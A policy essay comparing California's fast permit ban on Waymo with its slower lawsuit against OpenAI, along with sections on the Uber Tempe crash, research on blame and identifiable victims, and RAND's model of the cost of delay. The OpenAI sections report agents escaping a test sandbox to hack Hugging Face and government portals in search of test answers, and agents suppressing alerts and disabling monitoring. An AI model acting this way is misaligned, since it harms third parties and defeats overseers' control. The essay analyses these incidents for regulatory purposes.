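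Local critics think regulators have been too slow. The Austin school district complained in a letter quoted by Government Technology that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that in July the city's mayor, previously an enthusiast for the company, backed a bill in Congress on how automated vehicles behave around emergency crews. The construction-zone record supports these critics. Waymo declared its June fix complete, resumed freeway driving on its own judgement and had the same kind of incident again within months. A spokesman told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, so the DMV had already tried a milder response.

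The case for the ban would weaken if the DMV kept it after Waymo passed demanding tests. Without a published pass mark, Waymo can't know in advance what would be enough to lift the ban. Human drivers also crash into work zones, and the public can't tell whether the DMV is holding Waymo to a higher standard than them.

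## OpenAI in 2026: what governments could do after its agents attacked other organisations

Five days after the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The DMV could restrict Waymo by changing its permits, but Bonta had to ask a judge to restrict OpenAI because no company needs a permit to train or test a frontier model.

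### The attack on Hugging Face and the later disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, after switching off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and described it publicly on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

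The day before that announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model voluntarily.

Australia learned in September that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a non-public portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. By 10 October, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

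Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that the state counts 27 publicly disclosed incidents, about a third of that total. The total is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would be a rate of 8 percent, while 80 in 10 million would be one in 125,000. Robotaxi companies' crash counts are hard to interpret for the same reason when the companies don't report mileage.

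### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which prohibits activities that endanger or obstruct a considerable number of people.

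Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without adequate monitoring. He says that in the weeks before the July attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and close oversight while breaking its own internal policies. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

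Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He claims that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the state had to decide whether to sue without knowing how many incidents there had been or how serious they were.

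Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement.

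In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

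Other companies have the same problem. This doesn't excuse OpenAI if it broke the law, but it limits what the suit can achieve, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. The suit might also discourage disclosure. When KQED covered the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly reported containment failures, and a company that reported nothing would have been harder to sue. But Bonta's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little, and a legal duty to report would remove the advantage of staying silent.

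### Why California did not rely on its AI law

The heading of the complaint doesn't cite SB 53, California's law on frontier models. That law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED explains that this requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack harmed another company.

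One further category in SB 53 might fit other incidents. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which Bonta mentions in the suit. OpenAI has not published the details needed to tell whether the agents' conduct met SB 53's conditions.

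Bonta may also have chosen the laws he used because they allow a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. From January 2027, it will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states reserve these penalties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who earn more than $1 million a day on average. The faster reports could matter more than the fines, but only if the definition of an incident covers attacks like the one in July.

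### What other authorities could compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. If the FTC finds an unfair or deceptive practice, it can begin proceedings to stop the practice or ask a court for an injunction. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on such practices. The investigation could therefore produce information quickly but take longer to lead to restrictions.

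Australia has obtained apologies and public testimony. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company should have handled its response better. A committee can question witnesses and recommend laws, but it can't restrict a model. Australia also depended on OpenAI for the facts, because the company held the records of what its agents had done.

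The White House has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noted that the White House had considered requiring government tests and approval before models were released. Kevin Hassett, a presidential adviser, compared the idea to drug approval. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June instead allowed developers to choose whether the government could examine their models early.

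In September, six companies including OpenAI signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement is nonbinding but now has an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews will follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors could find weaknesses in how a company isolates its tests, but under the agreement a company that missed the deadline or rejected their advice would face public criticism rather than a legal penalty.

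### Whether anyone could have ordered OpenAI to stop

No American agency clearly had the power to order OpenAI to immediately stop developing its models. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, but somebody has to bring a case and present evidence of the danger. In July, the state didn't have OpenAI's internal records. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model on the European market, but its authority over models still in testing is disputed.

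Criminal law would have been a poor substitute. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally requires intentional unauthorised access, so a prosecutor would have had to show that people at OpenAI intended the intrusion. By OpenAI's account, they had not told the agents to leave the test environment.

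The closest precedent for an immediate stop restricted access to Anthropic's models rather than their development. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Anthropic said that the federal government had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic said that complying required it to disable the models for all customers.

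The government can therefore act against a model faster than California acted against Waymo. But a ban on foreign access might not stop American employees from continuing to train or test a model, and the July attack came from tests inside OpenAI. The June directive also shows the risk of acting fast. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but that it exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost access to both models for little gain in security.

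### Waymo and OpenAI in the same month

| | Waymo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Cars entered a closed freeway lane on 5 November and tried to pass police vehicles on 6 November | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| State's response | DMV order on 11 November | Lawsuit on 16 November |
| Delay | 6 days from the first incident | 118 days from OpenAI's announcement |
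| Immediate restriction | No driverless cars on California freeways | None |
| Burden of proof | Waymo must show that its corrections work | The state must show that OpenAI broke the law |

Counting from 18 May, when similar incidents began in the Bay Area, California took 177 days to act against Waymo, rather than six. That was longer than it took to act against OpenAI. More importantly, the DMV's order took effect without a trial, while the lawsuit left OpenAI free to continue testing until a judge decided otherwise.

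A permit gives an agency this leverage because driving without one is illegal, so the DMV only had to withdraw part of its permission. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the order covers both the deployment and driverless testing permits, so Waymo can't avoid it by calling its trips tests.

A permit also changes who benefits from delay. Waymo loses freeway business each week the ban lasts, which gives it a reason to provide evidence quickly. OpenAI can keep operating while its case proceeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Cruise lost its permits in 2023 partly because the DMV found that it had withheld information. Bonta, who makes a similar accusation against OpenAI, could only sue or ask a court to enforce his subpoenas.

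A judge can restrict a company before trial by granting a preliminary injunction, after weighing the state's chance of winning and the harm to each side. This can take months. California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 under the same Unfair Competition Law for treating drivers as contractors. A judge granted an injunction in August, an appeals court suspended it within days, and voters changed the rules in November before the injunction took effect.

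Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, says the contrast exists because existing regulators oversee physical products, while AI agents act in digital space across borders. But legislators could require permits for digital activities too, as they do for banks. OpenAI has offices and employees in California, so the state could pass a law requiring licences for its tests. Lansing also reports a transport journalist's view that Waymo cooperated because it needs a reputation for safety to expand to London and Japan. Waymo did stop freeway rides in other states, where California had no authority.

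To work quickly, a permit system for AI would still need incident reports. Even if an agency had been able to suspend OpenAI's tests in June, it couldn't have acted on the Medicare breach without knowing about it. The public had no way to watch an agent inside OpenAI's network as Californians could film a Waymo trying to pass the police.

### Recalling a model and recalling a fleet

A model that runs only on its developer's servers can be easier to withdraw than a fleet of cars. Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in June, whereas Waymo must keep its 4,488 recalled cars off freeways until it has fixed their software.

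An unreleased model has no public service to withdraw, so to remove the danger an authority would have to stop the company's tests, restrict employees' access to the model or order the company to delete it. The authority would then need to inspect the company's computers to check that the company had obeyed. Even if the company deleted the model, it might keep the training methods and data and produce a similar one later.

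Developers can't recall published weights, which also spread quickly. A model with 200 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 53 minutes. If an agency recalled 99 percent of Waymo's 4,488 cars, 45 would remain and the risk would fall by about 99 percent. But if 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99 percent deleted it, the remaining 100 could still remove its safeguards and copy it for anyone who asked.

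A host such as Hugging Face could take down a model's public files, which would make it harder to find and slow its spread. That might help if few people had downloaded it. But unlike Waymo, which can update all its cars, the developer could not push a correction to every copy. The case for checking a model before release is therefore strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights.

### The federal bills that would allow the government to block models

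By September 2026, Congress had many AI proposals but was unlikely to pass any. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of these Senate proposals had a date for a vote.

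Three more developed proposals were before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
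| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Almost as soon as the law passed, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt, a power the government lacked in July.

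Most of the bill's other measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. The bill will also lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

People who want stricter rules object that the FRONTIER Act lacks binding standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had called for the government, rather than companies, to set enforceable standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. All three proposals would leave those laws in place.

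Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill of its own. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft because it would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. A weak federal law could be worse than none if it removed powers the government already has.

Opponents of prior approval can point out that it would delay useful models and that American limits wouldn't bind developers in China. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A small model with the right tools can also cause damage, so a federal regulator would need to consider more than size.

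Approval before release would not have prevented the July attack, because it happened during testing. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this risk, since it would require evaluation before internal use as well as before release. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability. A law that required more such evaluations without setting standards for isolating the models could create more opportunities for escape.

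## The 2018 Uber death in Tempe and research on blame and identifiable victims

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2021) reports that 6,374 pedestrians were killed on American roads in 2018, and hardly any of the others became known outside their own towns. One explanation for the strict standard applied to automated cars is that people react more strongly to a named victim than to a statistic, and a future AI catastrophe has no named victims yet.

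### What the software and the safety driver did

The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

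| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
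| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It could have stopped in about 135 feet within the software's braking limits, so it had ample room when the radar first detected her. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

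Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The software would not brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision that hard braking could no longer prevent. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's engineers solved the frequency problem after the crash.

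Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. A police officer who drove the same car slowly along the road at night could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet, which is almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive operator would have had several seconds.

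But attention fades when people watch a machine that rarely needs them, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little about it. In autumn 2017, Uber cut operators from two per car to one, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the footage. The checks it did make over ten months caught 18 people breaking the ban on phones. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

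### Who paid for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). A year after the crash, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that with only one employee in the car, "It was not a question of if but when", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to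 endangerment* (2023).

The death affected testing much sooner. Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. It sold its self-driving division in 2020. NHPR reports that other companies slowed down too. But Arizona did not stop other companies from testing, and Waymo opened its driverless service in the same metropolitan area two and a half years later. The state did not write stricter rules at first, and in November 2019 it still did not review a company's safety plans before allowing tests.

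A named victim does not always provoke even this much of a response. Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck. The former NHTSA adviser who wrote for IEEE Spectrum had asked the Senate to regulate such systems a few weeks before Brown's death, and complains that the government still did not act after it. Brown had chosen to use Autopilot and was responsible for supervising it, whereas Herzberg had no part in Uber's experiment. That difference may have mattered more than whether the public knew the victim's name.

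### The identifiable victim effect and its replications

The identifiable victim effect is people's greater willingness to help a specific person than an equally needy person who has not yet been selected. It is hard to test because a name or photograph also gives people information about the victim, which may be what they are responding to. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by varying only whether the victim had already been randomly selected or was still to be selected.

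Their first experiment involved 76 students. Everyone started with $10, and then a draw decided who kept the money. Those who kept it could give some to a person who had lost theirs. Half of the givers drew that person's number before deciding how much to give, and half drew it afterwards. Neither group learned who the person was. Givers who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, 61 percent more than the $2.12 given by those who didn't.

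In the second experiment, researchers paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to build a house for a poor family. One version of the letter said the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and the other said it would choose later. Donations averaged $2.93 with the first version and $2.33 with the second, and 70 percent of people gave something with the first, compared with 57 percent with the second. This difference was barely statistically significant.

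Larger studies have not supported the effect. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, ran two experiments with 3,671 people in total. One repeated the comparison between a recipient already chosen and one still to be chosen, and the other gave a child's name, age and photograph. When people knew what their choice would do for the child, neither kind of identification increased giving. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people. Identifying a child affected people's feelings but did not raise the amounts they said they would donate, and in one study it lowered those amounts.

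A pooled analysis by Lee and Feeley in 2016 had already found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people helped. When Maier and colleagues later corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect almost disappeared.

It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 2003 experiments as settled science when explaining the gap between car and AI standards. But the later studies don't rule out every version of the explanation, because they measured small or hypothetical donations, while a governor deciding whether to suspend a company is responding to news coverage, public anger and the fear of a second death. Small and Loewenstein also found in 2005 that people punish a wrongdoer more harshly when chance has already determined who it is. In Tempe the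 public had one company to be angry with, whereas the other 6,373 deaths involved thousands of drivers, and no governor could have stopped them by suspending one permit.

### How safe people want automated cars to be

Surveys find that people demand more of automated cars even when nobody mentions a victim. In 2019, Liu, Yang and Xu published a survey of 499 people in China, who judged whether they would accept a stated frequency of traffic deaths from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. In both groups, acceptance fell roughly with the logarithm of the frequency. For an equal share of people to accept them, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Under a stricter criterion, the risk that half of the respondents would broadly accept was about a hundredth of the existing risk.

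If automated vehicles drove every mile in the United States, the first criterion would allow roughly 7,300 to 9,200 deaths a year and the second about 370, compared with 36,640 in 2025. Waymo's cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so for injuries they meet the first criterion but fall far short of the second. A fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would achieve a positive risk balance but meet neither criterion.

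Each respondent in this survey saw only one kind of vehicle, so respondents did not deliberately set a stricter standard for machines and may not have noticed that they were applying one. Frequencies of this size are also hard to grasp, so the factor of four to five is better evidence of the direction of people's preferences than of the number a regulator should adopt.

In 2021, after three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan offered two reasons why people demand such high levels of safety from self-driving cars. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she is safer than 80 percent of drivers would want a car at least as safe as she believes she is. The researchers found these attitudes hard to change.

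The second reason applies to whether people would ride in an automated car themselves, but it is a much weaker reason to keep such cars off the road. A driver who overrates her own skill should still prefer that a drunk or distracted driver in the next lane let an automated system drive. If regulators use these surveys to set a safety standard for everyone, the standard could therefore reflect people's overestimates of their own driving skill.

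### Human error, machine error and blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues tested in 2020 how people divide blame in cases like the one in Tempe. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while control was shared between a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

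The outcome in Tempe fits this pattern. The software failed to identify Herzberg, Vasquez failed to watch the road, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. The legal result has other explanations, since recklessness is easier to prove against a person than a corporation, and Uber did pay the family. But the experiments suggest that a jury could be too lenient with a car's software whenever a careless human is present. Awad and colleagues concluded that national rules may regulate such vehicles better than jury verdicts.

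A robotaxi has no human driver to blame. In 2025, De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues published three experiments with about 5,000 people on crashes in which an automated vehicle was not at fault. Participants held the automated vehicle's maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The automated vehicle stood out, so people more readily imagined how it might have avoided the crash. The New York report that counted a Tesla driver's 98 mph collision against Waymo may be an example of the same tendency.

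These results predict that people will judge driverless cars harshly and systems that share control with a person more mildly. Frontier models usually resemble the shared-control car. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a pathogen, most people would blame the terrorist more than the developer, even if the developer had left out an obvious safeguard. That would be a reasonable judgement of guilt, but it could put too little pressure on the developer to prevent the next attack. Awad and colleagues did not study chatbots, so applying their results to them is conjecture. The comparison fits less well when AI agents act without anyone's instruction, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

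### Chatbot deaths and California's SB 243

Frontier AI does have some named victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. It denied responsibility and blamed Raine's misuse of the product. This defence shifts attention to the human, which Awad and colleagues' findings suggest could help the company.

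| Event | Time after Setzer's death | Time after Raine's death |
|---|---|---|
| The family sues | 237 days | 137 days |
| Governor Newsom signs SB 243 | 593 days | 185 days |

SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. They must tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Garcia campaigned for the bill, which legislators introduced in January 2025, before Raine died.

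This only partly supports the explanation. Named deaths led to lawsuits within months and a law in less than two years. But Newsom had signed the frontier-model law SB 53 two weeks before SB 243, although no catastrophe or named victim had prompted it. On the day he signed SB 243, he also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. This suggests that a law can pass without named victims, and that having them does not ensure the strictest bill becomes law.

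The difference is clearer in enforcement. SB 243 lets an injured person sue, while SB 53 leaves fines to the state, partly because a risk spread over everyone has no individual plaintiff. Neither law sets an acceptable rate of harm.

We also can't tell from these deaths alone whether chatbots make suicide more or less common. In late 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. At the worldwide rate of roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some conversations may have prevented suicides, but prevented suicides don't lead to lawsuits. As with Waymo, a regulator would need a comparison group to measure the net effect, but could conclude without one that a chatbot should not encourage a child to die.

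### Whether the reactions are mistakes

The argument for calling the reaction to Tempe a mistake is that Herzberg's life was worth the same as each of the other 6,373. If public outcry over one death delays a technology that would prevent many, more people will die, and the public won't know who they are.

But her death was also evidence about Uber. By common estimates, its test cars had driven only about three million miles. American drivers killed about 0.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles in 2018, so average drivers would have had a 0.6 percent chance of killing a pedestrian over that distance, or somewhat more on city streets. Several companies were testing, which made it more likely that one of them would kill someone early on by bad luck. Even so, a regulator who knew nothing else had good reason to suspect that Uber was unusually dangerous, and the investigation confirmed it.

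A moral defence of the reaction starts from consent. Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's tests, and the company exposed her to a danger that it could have reduced cheaply by keeping a second operator in the car or watching its own camera footage. On this view, people have a right not to bear the risks of a company's carelessness, which is close to Koopman's objection about negligence. The argument is especially strong for testing, because pedestrians bear the danger now, while any safety benefits go mostly to other people later. It is weaker for a mature fleet that makes each pedestrian safer, because each then has a personal reason to accept the fleet.

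The right explains only some of what the studies found. De Freitas and colleagues found that people hold the maker of a faultless automated vehicle more liable than a human driver, which they should not do if they are responding to negligence. Liu and colleagues' respondents demanded a fourfold or fivefold improvement even though they had been told nothing about a careless company. Those reactions look more like mistakes, or at least preferences that need some other justification.

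For automated cars, the defensible part of the public reaction supports strict rules on how companies test, supervise and correct their vehicles. It does not justify banning a carefully run fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers because it is not five times as safe.

For frontier models, the same right supports stricter duties before anyone has died. Arizona law already recognises that people can be put in danger without being harmed. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means recklessly putting someone at substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not the harm follows. Anthropic's failure to screen its contractors' conversations for eleven months has no known victims, but that doesn't show the lapse was acceptable. Most such lapses would fall far short of a crime, because the danger to any particular person is small and remote. A regulator could still penalise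 them, as workplace inspectors penalise a missing guard rail before anyone falls.

Pointing out the inconsistency may not lead the public to support such duties. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors favour identifiable victims over statistical ones. Those people then gave less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, records that a later attempt to repeat the study did not find the identifiable victim effect at all, so the evidence for this result is weak too. If the pattern holds for regulation, telling voters that they overreact to robotaxi deaths would loosen the rules for cars without tightening those for AI.

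## RAND's model of the cost of waiting and its counterpart for frontier models

Human drivers keep killing people while regulators wait for better automated cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many Americans could die because of that wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have since built comparable models for advanced AI, and under some assumptions these models imply that a very high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting.

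### Launching early or waiting for near-perfection

Kalra and Groves compared letting consumers use automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the model calculates yearly deaths with and without automated vehicles under assumptions its user chooses, rather than predicting the future. The user sets how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly people adopt automated vehicles, how much extra travel the vehicles cause, and how safe they are at first and later.

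Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that launching the vehicles when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Across 500 possible futures, launching early saved more lives than waiting in most cases in the short term and in every case in the long term. Waiting saved nearly as many lives only if the vehicles improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible because driving software learns from experience on the road.

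RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of miles driven in the United States after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040, reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

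RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up working on automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. The report's main result is also easy to check with a simpler model.

Suppose human driving would kill 36,640 Americans a year, the 2025 figure, for the next 50 years. The lives saved in year *t* are then

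36,640 × *s*(*t*) × *a*(*t*)

where *s* is the automated share of miles and *a* is the reduction in deaths per mile. With an early launch, let *a* rise steadily from 10 to 90 percent over 15 years and *s* from zero to 80 percent over 40 years. With waiting, the vehicles arrive after 20 years, are 90 percent safer from the start and take 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles.

| Years from now | Lives saved by early launch | Lives saved by waiting | Cost of waiting |
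|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 52,000 | 0 | 52,000 |
| 30 | 275,000 | 44,000 | 231,000 |
| 50 | 770,000 | 396,000 | 374,000 |

RAND's totals are higher partly because it assumed travel would grow, but the ratio after 50 years is almost the same. Assuming a steady rise in adoption probably exaggerates the early savings, since new products tend to spread slowly at first.

The safety of the first vehicles hardly matters in this calculation, because nearly all the benefit comes from starting adoption sooner. If the vehicles started out no safer than human drivers and still became 90 percent safer within 15 years, the early launch would save only about 2,700 fewer lives, since few people would own one before they improved.

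### Backlash, extra trips and slow improvement

Kalra and Groves worried that early deaths could turn the public against the technology. Groves said it might "get put on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. If a backlash stopped the early launch after five years and nearly perfect vehicles returned 20 years later, the number of lives saved over 50 years would fall to about 277,000, fewer than by waiting. An early launch would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash exceeded about 76 percent.

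A short delay could be better than either policy. Postponing the whole programme by three years would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of a backlash from 30 percent to less than 14 percent. This supports Kalra's view that the best threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. So far, however, backlash has mostly affected individual companies, such as Uber after its fatal crash in Tempe.

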